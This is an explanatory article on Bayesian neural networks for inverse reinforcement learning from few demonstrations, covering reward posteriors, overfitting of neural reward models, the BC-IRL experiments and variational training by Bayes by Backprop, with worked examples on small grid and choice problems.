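# Bayesian neural networks for inverse reinforcement learning from few demonstrations

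## What are inverse reinforcement learning and a Bayesian neural network?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL instead searches for a reward function that would explain an expert's behaviour. Stuart Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 1998, but control theorists had already studied essentially the same question for decades as inverse optimal control, as Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) note in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

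The argument for inferring the expert's reward instead of copying the expert's actions directly is that the reward transfers better. Arora and Doshi (2018) point out in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a slight change in the environment can make a copied behaviour useless, while the reward behind it often still applies.

A Bayesian neural network is a neural network with a probability distribution over its parameters instead of one fixed setting. In inverse reinforcement learning, when the reward function is a neural network and the expert has supplied only a few examples, many different networks fit those examples about equally well. A distribution can represent all of these networks, whereas ordinary training picks one.

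### A decision problem on six squares

As an example, a cleaning robot works on a floor of six squares. It starts on square A, square B is wet, and square C has a charger.

| D | E | F |
|---|---|---|
| A (start) | B (wet) | C (charger) |

The robot can move one square up, down, left or right, as long as it stays on the floor. Entering C earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. Entering B earns −1, and every other move earns 0.

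This is a small Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions. It consists of a set of states (here the squares), a set of actions, transition probabilities for each next state after an action, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Every move in the example succeeds, but the framework also covers a robot that sometimes skids. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the fourth move is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 at the start.

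A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. An optimal policy achieves the largest expected discounted sum of rewards. The Q-value of an action, written Q*(s, a), is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big],$$

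where s′ is the next state. At A, going right means −1 for the wet square and then a discounted 1 for the charger, so the Q-value is −1 + 0.9 = −0.1. Going up starts the dry detour through D, E and F, and its Q-value is 0.729. The detour is optimal.

### From behaviour back to reward

Now suppose we know everything except the reward function r, and we also have a demonstration, which is a recorded sequence of states and the expert's actions in them. Here the expert goes up from A, right from D, right from E and down from F. The inverse problem is to recover r. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, an early paper by Ng and Russell, describes the solution as the set of all reward functions for which the observed policy is optimal. Such sets contain many functions.

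Real experts also make mistakes, so most methods need a model of how reward leads to action that leaves room for error. The usual choice is the Boltzmann expert model, in which the expert picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value times a rationality coefficient β. Assume further that the choices are independent once the Q-values are fixed. The probability of the whole set of demonstrations D is then a product of terms, one for each recorded choice:

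$$p(D \mid r) = \prod_{(s,a)\in D} \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

Each fraction is a softmax, a formula that turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With β close to 0, the modelled expert chooses at random. With β = 2 it moves up from A 84% of the time, and with β = 5 about 98% of the time. For the full four-move demonstration at β = 2, the product is roughly 0.84 × 0.58 × 0.54 × 0.59, or 0.16. The likelihood is this product as a function of the reward.

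Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning models whole paths instead of single actions. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes each stretch of road by features such as its type and speed limit, and takes the reward to be a weighted sum of them. Many distributions over paths have the same average feature totals as the expert's paths. The method selects the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference beyond matching those totals. When each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, and the method learns the weights that make the demonstrated paths most probable. Path-level and action-level models can assign different probabilities to the same route even when the rewards are the same. In an example by Ziebart and colleagues, three equally good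 routes join two points. The path-level model gives each route a probability of one third, but the action-level model gives one route 50% and the others 25% each, because it divides probability at every fork. When outcomes are random, maximising the entropy of whole paths creates a bias towards actions with uncertain, possibly risky results. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) therefore recommends causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the expert's choices given what the expert could know at the time.

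In its usual form the maximum-entropy method returns a point estimate, a single reward function with no statement of how uncertain it is. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead treated the expert's actions as evidence and applied Bayes' rule to the rewards:

$$p(r \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid r)\, p(r)}{p(D)}$$

The prior p(r) is the probability assigned to each reward function before seeing the demonstrations. The likelihood p(D | r) is the product above, and p(D) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result, p(r | D), is the reward posterior.

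Suppose only two reward functions are possible on the six squares, and both are equally plausible at first. Entering B carries a penalty of 1 under the first, while B is an ordinary square under the second. The demonstrated detour has a likelihood of about 0.156 under the first and about 0.046 under the second. After one demonstration, the posterior probability that the expert minds the wet floor is 0.156 / (0.156 + 0.046), or about 77%. This is evidence but far from proof, because an expert with β = 2 quite often takes a detour for no reason.

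In practice, the candidate reward functions form a continuum, and the prior matters more. Ramachandran and Amir suggested a uniform prior for someone who knows nothing about the rewards. If most states probably have negligible reward, they suggested a Gaussian or Laplacian prior, both of which peak at zero. For planning tasks, where a few goal states have high reward and the rest have little, they suggested a prior with peaks at both ends of the reward range.

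The difficulty is computational, because the prior is over rewards but the likelihood needs Q-values, and a Q-value depends on everything that can happen later. The two hypotheses about the wet floor differ only in the reward for entering B, but that difference changes the probability of the expert's action at A, D and E. An algorithm therefore has to solve the decision problem again for each candidate reward before it can evaluate the likelihood. This takes a moment on six squares, but for a robot with a camera it may take a complete reinforcement-learning run. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that standard Bayesian IRL may need thousands of such solutions. Much of the later work on sampling and approximation tries to avoid this repeated computation.

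### Neural networks with uncertain weights

A reward function for the six squares needs at most six numbers. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) argues that many problems of realistic size need a function that generalises from some states to others, and that weighted sums of hand-picked features are too limited for this. A neural network is a more flexible function. It passes its input through several layers, each of which forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a fixed non-linear function to them. The multipliers in those sums are the network's weights, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit the data. A reward network takes a description of a state, such as a camera image or a list of measurements, and outputs a reward.

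Ordinary training ends with one value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network has a prior p(w) over all the weights w together, and the data turn it into a weight posterior. If $r_w$ is the reward function that the network computes with weights w, Bayes' rule reads

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid r_w)\, p(w),$$

with the same Boltzmann likelihood as before. The formula is simple, but nobody can evaluate it exactly for a network of useful size. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, used variational inference, which replaces the true posterior by the closest member of a simpler family of distributions.

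A Bayesian neural network predicts by averaging over the posterior distribution of its weights. Suppose we draw a hundred settings of the weights from the posterior, so that more probable settings turn up more often. Each setting defines a complete reward network. For a given state, the mean of the hundred outputs is the predicted reward, and their spread indicates how uncertain the reward remains after the demonstrations. The exact average is over every possible setting, which Blundell and colleagues liken to an ensemble of infinitely many networks. Near the demonstrated states, the likelihood rules out many settings, so the remaining networks should give roughly the same ranking of actions. Far from the demonstrations, little besides the prior constrains the networks, so the spread should be wide, though whether it is in practice depends on the prior and on how the posterior is approximated.

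Uncertainty about the network's weights matters here only because it produces uncertainty about the reward function. Two quite different settings of the weights can compute the same reward function, and then it makes no difference which of them is right. A posterior over rewards also doesn't require a posterior over weights, because a network with fixed weights can output a mean and a standard deviation for each reward. The literature calls both kinds of method Bayesian, so it helps to check whether a given method represents uncertainty about weights, rewards or Q-values.

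### Doubt about the reward and noise in the expert

The six squares also show two kinds of uncertainty. If the wet floor does lower the reward by 1, the modelled expert with β = 2 still steps onto it from A 16% of the time. This randomness in the expert's actions would remain even if everyone knew the reward. Doubt about whether the wet floor lowers the reward at all is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data, and more demonstrations could reduce it.

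A single predicted probability combines the expert's randomness with the observer's uncertainty about the reward. The expert goes up from A with probability 84% under one hypothesis and 42% under the other, and weighting these by the posterior gives 74%. The 74% alone is not enough to tell whether the expert is erratic or the observer is uncertain. This matters because another demonstration helps reduce the observer's uncertainty but does not make the expert less erratic. Some uncertainty about the reward may remain even with unlimited demonstrations, because different reward functions can lead to identical behaviour.

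### Why demonstrations are few

Demonstrations are sometimes plentiful. Ziebart and colleagues had location records of more than 3,000 hours of driving by 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, and Gleave and Toyer observe that car manufacturers can learn from their customers' driving at little cost. In both cases, people would have driven anyway, in vehicles that could record them.

In robotics, demonstrations are seldom plentiful. In *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues (2025) describe real-world data collection as "costly, time consuming, and unsafe". Arora and Doshi recount one of the best-known successes of IRL, in which a remotely controlled helicopter was taught advanced manoeuvres by inferring an expert operator's preferences over 24 features of the flight. Each new demonstration like this takes the time of an operator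 with rare skills and puts an aircraft at risk.

Household robots face an everyday version of the problem. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) gives the example of a person who shows a robot once how to put a vase in the centre of a table. The robot cannot tell from this whether the person wants the vase in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a particular cup. A second and third demonstration with the cups moved would help, but owners will not keep giving them for long.

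### How to measure success

Comparing the inferred reward with the true one, number by number, is a poor test. Doubling every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, while a small error in one crucial state can ruin it. Arora and Doshi therefore favour comparing what the resulting policies achieve. The apprentice policy π is the behaviour computed from the inferred reward. Its expected value difference, in the notation of Brown and colleagues, is

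$$\mathrm{EVD}(\pi, r) = V_r^{\pi^*} - V_r^{\pi},$$

where $V_r^{\pi}$ is the expected discounted sum of true rewards under the policy π, and π* is the optimal policy. An apprentice that wrongly treats B as dry walks straight through it and collects −0.1 where 0.729 was available, an expected value difference of 0.829. To compute this one must know the true reward, which is why the measure belongs mostly to simulations.

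Expected value difference scores the behaviour but doesn't test the method's stated uncertainty, which can be checked using credible intervals. A 90% credible interval for a state's reward is a range that contains the true value with 90% probability under the posterior. A method is well calibrated if such stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Bajgar and colleagues checked calibration on 100 randomly generated grids by counting how often a state's true reward fell inside the method's 90% interval. A share near 90% indicates good calibration on average, while a much lower share means that the intervals are too narrow and the method is overconfident.

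However, a method can be calibrated without learning anything. If an experimenter draws the true rewards from the prior, a method that ignores the demonstrations and reports the prior's intervals will be perfectly calibrated. The width of the intervals therefore matters as much as their coverage.

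## Why do neural reward models overfit when demonstrations are few?

A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training sample that do not hold elsewhere. In inverse reinforcement learning, an overfitted model may predict poorly, giving high probability to the actions in its training demonstrations but low probability to what the same expert does in other demonstrations. Testing the model on held-out demonstrations reveals this problem (a later section looks at such likelihood curves from 2026). The inferred reward may also transfer poorly, leading to bad behaviour when the apprentice starts in new places or the environment changes, and the expected value difference in new environments reveals this.

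A reward model can predict the expert's behaviour poorly and still give the apprentice a good policy. On the six squares, the demonstrated detour has a likelihood of 0.16 under the true reward with β = 2. Multiplying every reward by 5 raises the likelihood to 0.61, so maximising likelihood favours the inflated reward. The optimal policy stays the same, so the apprentice performs just as well. But the inflated model predicts that the expert will step from A onto the wet square about 1 time in 4,000, while the real expert does so 16% of the time. The model is overconfident because its only demonstration happened to contain no mistakes. Conversely, a reward that only marks the demonstrated route can predict further demonstrations from the same start but give no guidance from anywhere else.

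### How the demonstrations enter the training

The maximum-entropy model makes it easy to see where the trouble starts. Written out for actions with only one possible outcome, its probability for a path ζ is

$$p(\zeta \mid r) = \frac{1}{Z(r)} \exp\Big(\sum_{s \in \zeta} r(s)\Big),$$

where Z(r) adds up the exponentials for all possible paths. Let $\mu_D(s)$ be the average number of visits to state s per demonstration. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is

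$$L = \sum_s \mu_D(s)\, r(s) - \log Z(r).$$

If r(s) rises slightly, log Z rises in proportion to the number of visits that the model itself expects to s, written $\mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]$. The derivative of L with respect to r(s) is therefore $\mu_D(s) - \mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]$, demonstrated visits minus expected visits. When a network with weights w computes the reward, the chain rule adds one factor:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \sum_s \big(\mu_D(s) - \mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]\big)\, \frac{\partial r_w(s)}{\partial w}.$$

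*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* trains a reward network by comparing how often the demonstrations and the model's policy visit each state. At each training step, the network computes a reward for every state, and a planner works out how often the resulting policy would visit each one. The method subtracts these frequencies from those in the demonstrations, then uses backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing how each weight affects the output, to turn the differences into weight updates. A weight-decay term also pulls the weights towards zero. If every demonstration goes through state E but only 60% of the model's paths do, the difference is 0.4 and pushes the reward of E upwards.

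The demonstrations affect this gradient only through the visit counts $\mu_D$, and with few demonstrations these are very noisy. Suppose 20% of the expert's trajectories visit a certain state, once each. Five trajectories estimate that share with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 / 5} \approx 0.18,$$

or 18 percentage points, almost as much as the share itself. There is a 33% chance that none of the five visits the state and a 26% chance that two or more do. To bring the standard error down to 2 points, the expert would have to supply 400 demonstrations.

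The planner can compute the expected visits exactly if it has the transition probabilities, so they have no sampling error. If the model of the expert is right, the expected visits at the expert's true reward equal the true 20%, and the gradient there consists entirely of sampling error from the demonstrations. Training therefore moves away from the true reward until the model's visits match those in the sample. If none of the five trajectories visited the state, no finite reward gives an exact match, and a sufficiently flexible network can keep improving the likelihood by lowering the reward there.

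Noisy counts also hurt simpler models. Boularias and Chaib-Draa modelled rewards as weighted sums of features and found that, when demonstrations covered only a small part of a large state space, the learned policies were highly sensitive to errors in the estimated feature counts. But a network has more ways to fit the noise. One test in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a 32 × 32 grid of randomly placed coloured objects, where the reward depends on the distances to two of the colours and any others are distractions. It compares a network with a Gaussian process, which here assumes that states with similar features have similar rewards. The Gaussian process did well with few demonstrations, while the network needed more to catch up. Both coped with added distracting colours, but the network overfitted slightly more.

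### Why a few fixed features need less data

A linear reward has the form $r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where φ(s) is a list of k known features. Here $\partial r/\partial w$ is φ(s), so the gradient depends only on k feature totals. Visits to many states contribute to the same total, so much of the noise in the individual counts averages out.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a guarantee. Their algorithm looks for a policy whose expected discounted feature totals match the expert's. They assume features between 0 and 1 and true weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy then earns within ε of what the expert earns, provided the number of demonstrations m satisfies

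$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

For each feature, the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to stray from its expected value. The bound contains a logarithm because all k estimates must be accurate at once, and a factor of k because the k errors are combined into a single distance. The number of states does not appear in the bound.

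The bound is very conservative. For five features, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.1 and a tolerance of 1 (where total reward cannot exceed 10), it gives about 4,600 demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng needed far fewer in practice. They divided a 128 × 128 grid into 64 regions with one feature each, and their algorithm approached the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, while methods that copied actions needed many more. Specifying in advance which regions had nonzero reward reduced the number further.

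How the bound grows is more informative than its absolute size. If each of the 16,384 squares on that grid had its own feature, the reward could take any shape, but the bound would require about 450 times as many demonstrations as it does for 64 regions. A neural network has no fixed k for the formula, because it also learns its features from the demonstrations. The guarantee also covers only how well the apprentice performs in the environment of the demonstrations, and Abbeel and Ng stress that their algorithm need not recover the true reward.

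*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that, for rewards that are linear in fixed features, the error falls in proportion to 1/n with n demonstrations, where earlier results gave 1/√n. The proof does not assume that the demonstrations cover all states. The error is the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the expert's and the apprentice's trajectories, minus the divergence that would remain under the best reward in the class. The features may come from a pretrained network, but the result applies only if the demonstrations are then used to adjust just the linear weights on top of it.

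### States the expert never visited

Collecting more demonstrations of the same kind reduces the noise in the visit counts but does little about states that none of them reach. For such a state the visit difference is $-\mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]$, so training lowers the reward there until the model's own paths no longer pass through it and the difference becomes zero. On the demonstrated states the model starts with too few visits, so training raises the reward. The learned reward can therefore be high along the expert's route and low beside it. Further away, where neither the expert nor the model goes, nothing constrains the reward directly, so its values depend on the initial weights and on side effects of fitting other states.

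Many weight settings can therefore fit the same demonstrations. In the cleaning example, B is the only wet square and also the middle square of the bottom row. One network may penalise the water and another the position. Both give the same rewards on this floor, but their rewards differ if water is spilled on E. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) describes this as absorbing spurious correlations and attributes it to scarce demonstrations from mixed sources. The paper adds a penalty intended to favour relationships that hold across the sources, and reports better policies after the environment's dynamics change.

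Mixed sources can also cause a more extreme failure. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) models several demonstrators with one shared reward plus a personal deviation for each. Without a further constraint, the model can set the shared reward to zero and fit each person's data through the deviations alone, learning nothing about the common task. To address this, the paper penalizes large deviations. More varied data would help in all these cases, but it would not resolve the ambiguity that remains even with unlimited demonstrations.

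### The BC-IRL experiments

*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) most directly tests whether neural rewards transfer. The paper claims that leading maximum-entropy methods overfit to the demonstrations because they train the network to separate expert from non-expert behaviour, which it can do just by assigning high values along the demonstrated paths.

In the simplest task Szot and colleagues used, a point moves on a plane towards a goal at the centre. The expert supplied four five-step demonstrations, one from each corner. They learned rewards with several methods, then discarded the policies and used the rewards to train new ones from start positions that did not overlap with the old ones. One method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), trains the reward network as part of a classifier that distinguishes the expert's behaviour from the learner's. Its reward formed an X, with high values along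 the four demonstrated paths and uniformly low values elsewhere. New policies trained on it ended at a mean squared distance of 0.53 from the goal, compared with 0.04 for BC-IRL. The distance was still 0.36 for a version of maximum-entropy IRL that computed Z exactly, so a poor approximation of Z cannot fully explain the overfitting.

These averages come from three training runs, and the standard errors for AIRL (0.78) and exact maximum entropy (0.62) are larger than the averages. The X-shaped reward did peak near the goal, and the AIRL policy got to within 0.08 after 15 million training steps instead of 5 million. A perfect planner would presumably have found the peak at once, but the reward lacked a slope to guide a learner towards it, which is a milder defect than rewarding the wrong place.

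BC-IRL trains the reward differently. The name stands for behavioural cloning inverse reinforcement learning, and behavioural cloning means copying the expert's actions by supervised learning. An inner step changes the policy's parameters θ so that it collects more of the current reward, and an outer step measures how far the updated policy's actions are from the expert's:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J(\theta, r_w), \qquad \min_w \sum_{(s,a) \in D} \big(\pi_{\theta'}(s) - a\big)^2.$$

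Here J is the expected sum of rewards and α is a step size. Since θ′ depends on the reward weights w, the method can differentiate through the policy update and adjust w so that the next update brings the policy closer to the expert. The policy explores while it learns, so the reward must also guide it in states outside the demonstrations. On the plane, the learned reward formed a smooth bowl around the goal. The method still returns a point estimate, and it works only with reinforcement-learning updates that are differentiable in the reward.

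In a harder task, a simulated robot arm with seven joints had to bring its hand within 10 cm of a goal. The 100 demonstrations used goals inside a cube with 20 cm sides, and the test goals came from larger cubes. The table gives success rates for new policies trained on the transferred reward and for old policies reused without further training.

| Side of test cube | BC-IRL, new policy | AIRL, new policy | AIRL, old policy | Behavioural cloning |
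|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 89% | 86% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 57% | 56% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 38% | 35% |

The AIRL reward beat the copied behaviour by almost 40 points at 40 cm, but it had no advantage at 55 cm, in a cube with about 21 times the volume of the original. In a third task, with a three-fingered robot and a single demonstration, BC-IRL ended roughly half as far from the goal as AIRL in the widest test.

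AIRL's failure at 55 cm did not come from having too few demonstrations. When Szot and colleagues trained it on 5, 25, 50 and 100 demonstrations from the small cube, it succeeded in 42%, 48%, 40% and 38% of the trials in the large one. A lack of coverage can explain this pattern, but noise in the visit counts cannot. BC-IRL does not always have a clear advantage. When an obstacle blocked the way on the plane, it ended 0.79 from the goal in the new start positions, with a standard error of 0.65, while exact maximum entropy ended 0.83 away.

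Later work suggests that overfitting to the demonstrations is only one reason a transferred reward may fail. Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found in *EvIL* that rewards from modern deep methods often fail to train a good new policy even in the original environment. Older algorithms solved the full reinforcement-learning problem after each reward update. Newer ones save time by improving the policy only a little between updates, so the final reward may suit only the policy trained alongside it. In the BC-IRL experiments, for example, guided cost learning reached the goal almost exactly during reward learning, but a new policy trained on its final reward, from the same start positions, ended 2.07 away from the goal. Sapora and colleagues improved retraining with an ensemble of reward networks, random policy resets and a more stable loss function.

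### Do large networks have to overfit?

A restrictive reward model needs fewer demonstrations than a flexible network only if its assumptions are roughly true. Another test in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a grid of red and blue squares. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine squares in a neighbourhood are blue and negative if exactly five are. The Gaussian process did worse than the network and needed more demonstrations, because it assumes that similar neighbourhoods have similar rewards, which is false in this test.

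Inferred rewards are usually said to transfer better than copied actions, which is also a reason for optimism. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) adds that the regret bounds for behavioural cloning, which limit how much reward it may lose, grow with the square of the task's length. The robot arm results partly support this, since AIRL's reward was far better than cloning at 40 cm but no better at 55 cm.

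There is also evidence that very little data can be enough for imitation. In *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave their algorithm a single expert trajectory on each of four simulated locomotion tasks. With a reward network of two hidden layers of 64 units, the learned policies reached between 83% and 99.5% of the expert's score, while behavioural cloning reached 13% at best. But a running robot repeats its gait many times in one recording, so a single trajectory may contain a lot of information. Each result is an average of three runs, and the tests did not include new environments or new policies trained on the final reward.

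The same work shows that, for a reward network with one hidden layer of m units, training converges to a global optimum of the likelihood of the recorded demonstrations as m grows. The result assumes random initial weights, fixed output weights and a finite set of actions, and the proofs rely on the network behaving almost like a linear function near its starting point. This convergence does not rule out overfitting, because the global optimum may be a reward that perfectly fits the chance features of five trajectories.

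One corollary does address sample size. It states that the expected log-likelihood falls short of that of the true reward by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of demonstrations is at least

$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2 m^2 (1-\gamma)^2} \ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

The width appears in the denominator, so wider networks supposedly need less data. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, a network of width 1,000 would need about 7 demonstrations, and one of width 10,000 would need fewer than one. The factor seems to come from the 1/m that scales the network's output. The proof also wrongly applies Hoeffding's inequality to the fitted weights as if they had been chosen before seeing the demonstrations, when training chose them because they fit those demonstrations. A sound argument would have to bound the error for all the weight settings that training might select, and such bounds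 usually grow with the flexibility of the network. The result of Zhang and colleagues therefore gives no assurance for small samples, and since it concerns only the log-likelihood, even a repaired version would not cover behaviour in unvisited states.

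## How can a distribution over network weights limit overfitting?

Maximum-likelihood training selects a single reward network, even when many others fit the demonstrations almost as well. A problem with one decision and no planning is enough to show how using a posterior changes the result.

### Five identical choices

Suppose the expert must cross either a tiled room (option A) or a carpeted room (option B), and the task then ends, so the Q-value of each option is simply its reward. We watch five such choices, and the expert picks A every time. With β = 1, the Boltzmann expert model depends only on the reward gap $d = r_A - r_B$:

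$$p(D \mid d) = \left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}\right)^5$$

This likelihood is 0.53 at a gap of 2, 0.97 at a gap of 5 and 0.9998 at a gap of 10. It keeps rising with the gap, so maximum likelihood increases the gap without limit and predicts that the expert will never choose B. Yet an expert who picks A only 80% of the time would produce the same five choices about one time in three.

Now give the two rewards independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1). The gap then has an N(0, 2) prior, and its log posterior is

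$$\log p(d \mid D) = -5\log(1+e^{-d}) - \frac{d^2}{4} + \text{constant}.$$

The derivative is zero where $5/(1+e^{d}) = d/2$, at d ≈ 1.63. There the model predicts A with 84% probability. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and curvature at the peak. The second derivative at 1.63 is about −1.18, so the standard deviation is 1/√1.18 ≈ 0.92. Numerical integration of the exact posterior gives a mean of 1.78 and a standard deviation of 0.95, so the approximation is reasonable even with five observations.

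These five choices may also be evidence about a decision the expert never faced. If the rewards in the new decision are unrelated to the first two, its gap keeps the prior mean of 0 and standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. But suppose the reward network has one weight for each type of floor, and the new decision is between tiles and wood. The weight for tiles enters both gaps, which gives them a prior correlation of 0.5. The new gap's mean then moves half as far as the first gap's, to 0.82, and the new gap's variance becomes 2 × (1 − 0.25) + 0.25 × 0.92² ≈ 1.71.

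| Decision | Posterior mean of the gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles or carpet (demonstrated) | 1.63 | 0.92 |
| Tiles or wood (shares a weight) | 0.82 | 1.31 |
| Unrelated options | 0 | 1.41 |

Shared weights let a network generalise, and here they also determine how far its uncertainty falls away from the data.

### The weight posterior and the reward posterior

In a problem with several steps, Q-values take the place of single rewards. Written out in full, the weight posterior is

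$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(w) \prod_{(s,a)\in D} \frac{e^{\beta Q^*_w(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*_w(s,a')}},$$

where $Q^*_w$ solves the Bellman equation for the rewards $r_w$. The weights therefore affect the likelihood in two stages. The network turns them into rewards, and a planner turns the rewards into Q-values.

Gradient-based training needs the derivative through both stages. Differentiating the Bellman equation gives, wherever the best action is unique,

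$$\nabla_w Q^*_w(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t\, \nabla_w r_w(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

with the expectation over paths that start with action a in state s and then follow the optimal policy. On the six squares, raising the reward for the wet square B by 0.1 raises the Q-value of going right from the start by 0.1. It leaves the Q-value of going up unchanged, because the best route from there avoids B. The demonstrated move up then becomes less probable, so the gradient pushes the reward of B down.

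Each draw of w from the weight posterior gives one sample from the reward posterior. All the rewards in one sample come from the same weights, so the samples preserve correlations such as the one between the two floor choices. Separate error bars for each state would not show these correlations.

### The variational objective

Markov chain Monte Carlo methods can draw samples from the true reward posterior, but they scale poorly to high dimensions, as Bajgar and colleagues observe in their 2026 work. Variational inference instead minimises the KL divergence between a simpler distribution q(w) and the weight posterior. Inserting Bayes' rule into the definition of that divergence gives

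$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid D)\big) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(w) - \log p(w) - \log p(D \mid r_w)\big] + \log p(D).$$

The first two terms in the expectation form the KL divergence from the prior. Rearranging,

$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid r_w)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)}_{\mathcal{L}(q)} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid D)\big).$$

The left side does not depend on q, so raising $\mathcal{L}(q)$ brings q closer to the posterior. Computing $\mathcal{L}$ requires only the prior and the likelihood, both of which an algorithm can evaluate. Its first term rewards fit to the demonstrations, and the second penalises departure from the prior.

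In the five-choice example we can evaluate the objective for different normal distributions over the gap:

| q(d) | Expected log-likelihood | KL from the prior | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, s.d. 1.41 (the prior) | −4.51 | 0 | −4.51 |
| Mean 1.63, s.d. 0.20 | −0.91 | 2.13 | −3.04 |
| Mean 1.63, s.d. 0.92 | −1.19 | 0.81 | −2.00 |

The narrow distribution fits the choices slightly better than the wide one, but its KL divergence is much larger. As the narrow distribution shrinks to a single point, this divergence goes to infinity. The wide distribution comes close to the maximum possible value, log p(D) ≈ −1.98.

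With a mean-field approximation, which treats all weights as independent, each weight has its own mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$. If the prior on every weight is N(0, τ²), the KL term has a closed form:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_j \left[\log\frac{\tau}{\sigma_j} + \frac{\sigma_j^2 + \mu_j^2}{2\tau^2} - \frac{1}{2}\right].$$

The $\mu_j^2$ term pulls the means towards zero. The sum of the other terms is smallest when $\sigma_j = \tau$, so the distribution of a weight that has no effect on the likelihood returns to the prior.

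A few demonstrations can move q only slightly from the prior. In the example, the prior already achieves −4.51 and no log-likelihood can exceed 0, so the best q has a KL divergence of at most 4.51. If a network with 10,000 weights has the same prior on the gap, that is at most 0.00045 per weight on average, and a typical mean can move by no more than about 3% of its prior standard deviation. Many small shifts can still change the reward usefully, but the weights stay almost as noisy as before training. This matches an observation in *Bayesian Learning of Neural Network Architectures* (2019) that, with little data and too many weights, the KL term regularises strongly and noise in the weights dominates. An oversized Bayesian network may then underfit rather than overfit.

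### One step of Bayes by Backprop

Blundell and colleagues maximise the objective by gradient descent on its negative, with an algorithm they call Bayes by Backprop. Their networks predict labels directly, so a reward network needs an extra planning stage. One training step then works as follows:

1. For each weight, draw a number ε from N(0, 1) and set w = μ + σε. To keep σ positive, the algorithm stores a parameter ρ and computes σ = log(1 + e^ρ).
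2. Run the reward network with these weights on all the states, and solve the decision problem for the Q-values.
3. Compute the sampled cost f = log q(w) − log p(w) − log p(D | r_w).
4. Backpropagate through the Q-values and the network to get ∂f/∂w. Because w = μ + σε, the gradient for μ is ∂f/∂w + ∂f/∂μ, and the gradient for ρ is (∂f/∂w) × ε/(1 + e^(−ρ)) + ∂f/∂ρ.
5. Subtract a small multiple of these gradients from μ and ρ, then start again with new noise.

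The noise ε does not depend on μ or ρ, so the gradients are correct on average even with one draw per step. If the KL divergence has a closed form, that form can replace the sampled terms. Blundell and colleagues found that neither version performed better.

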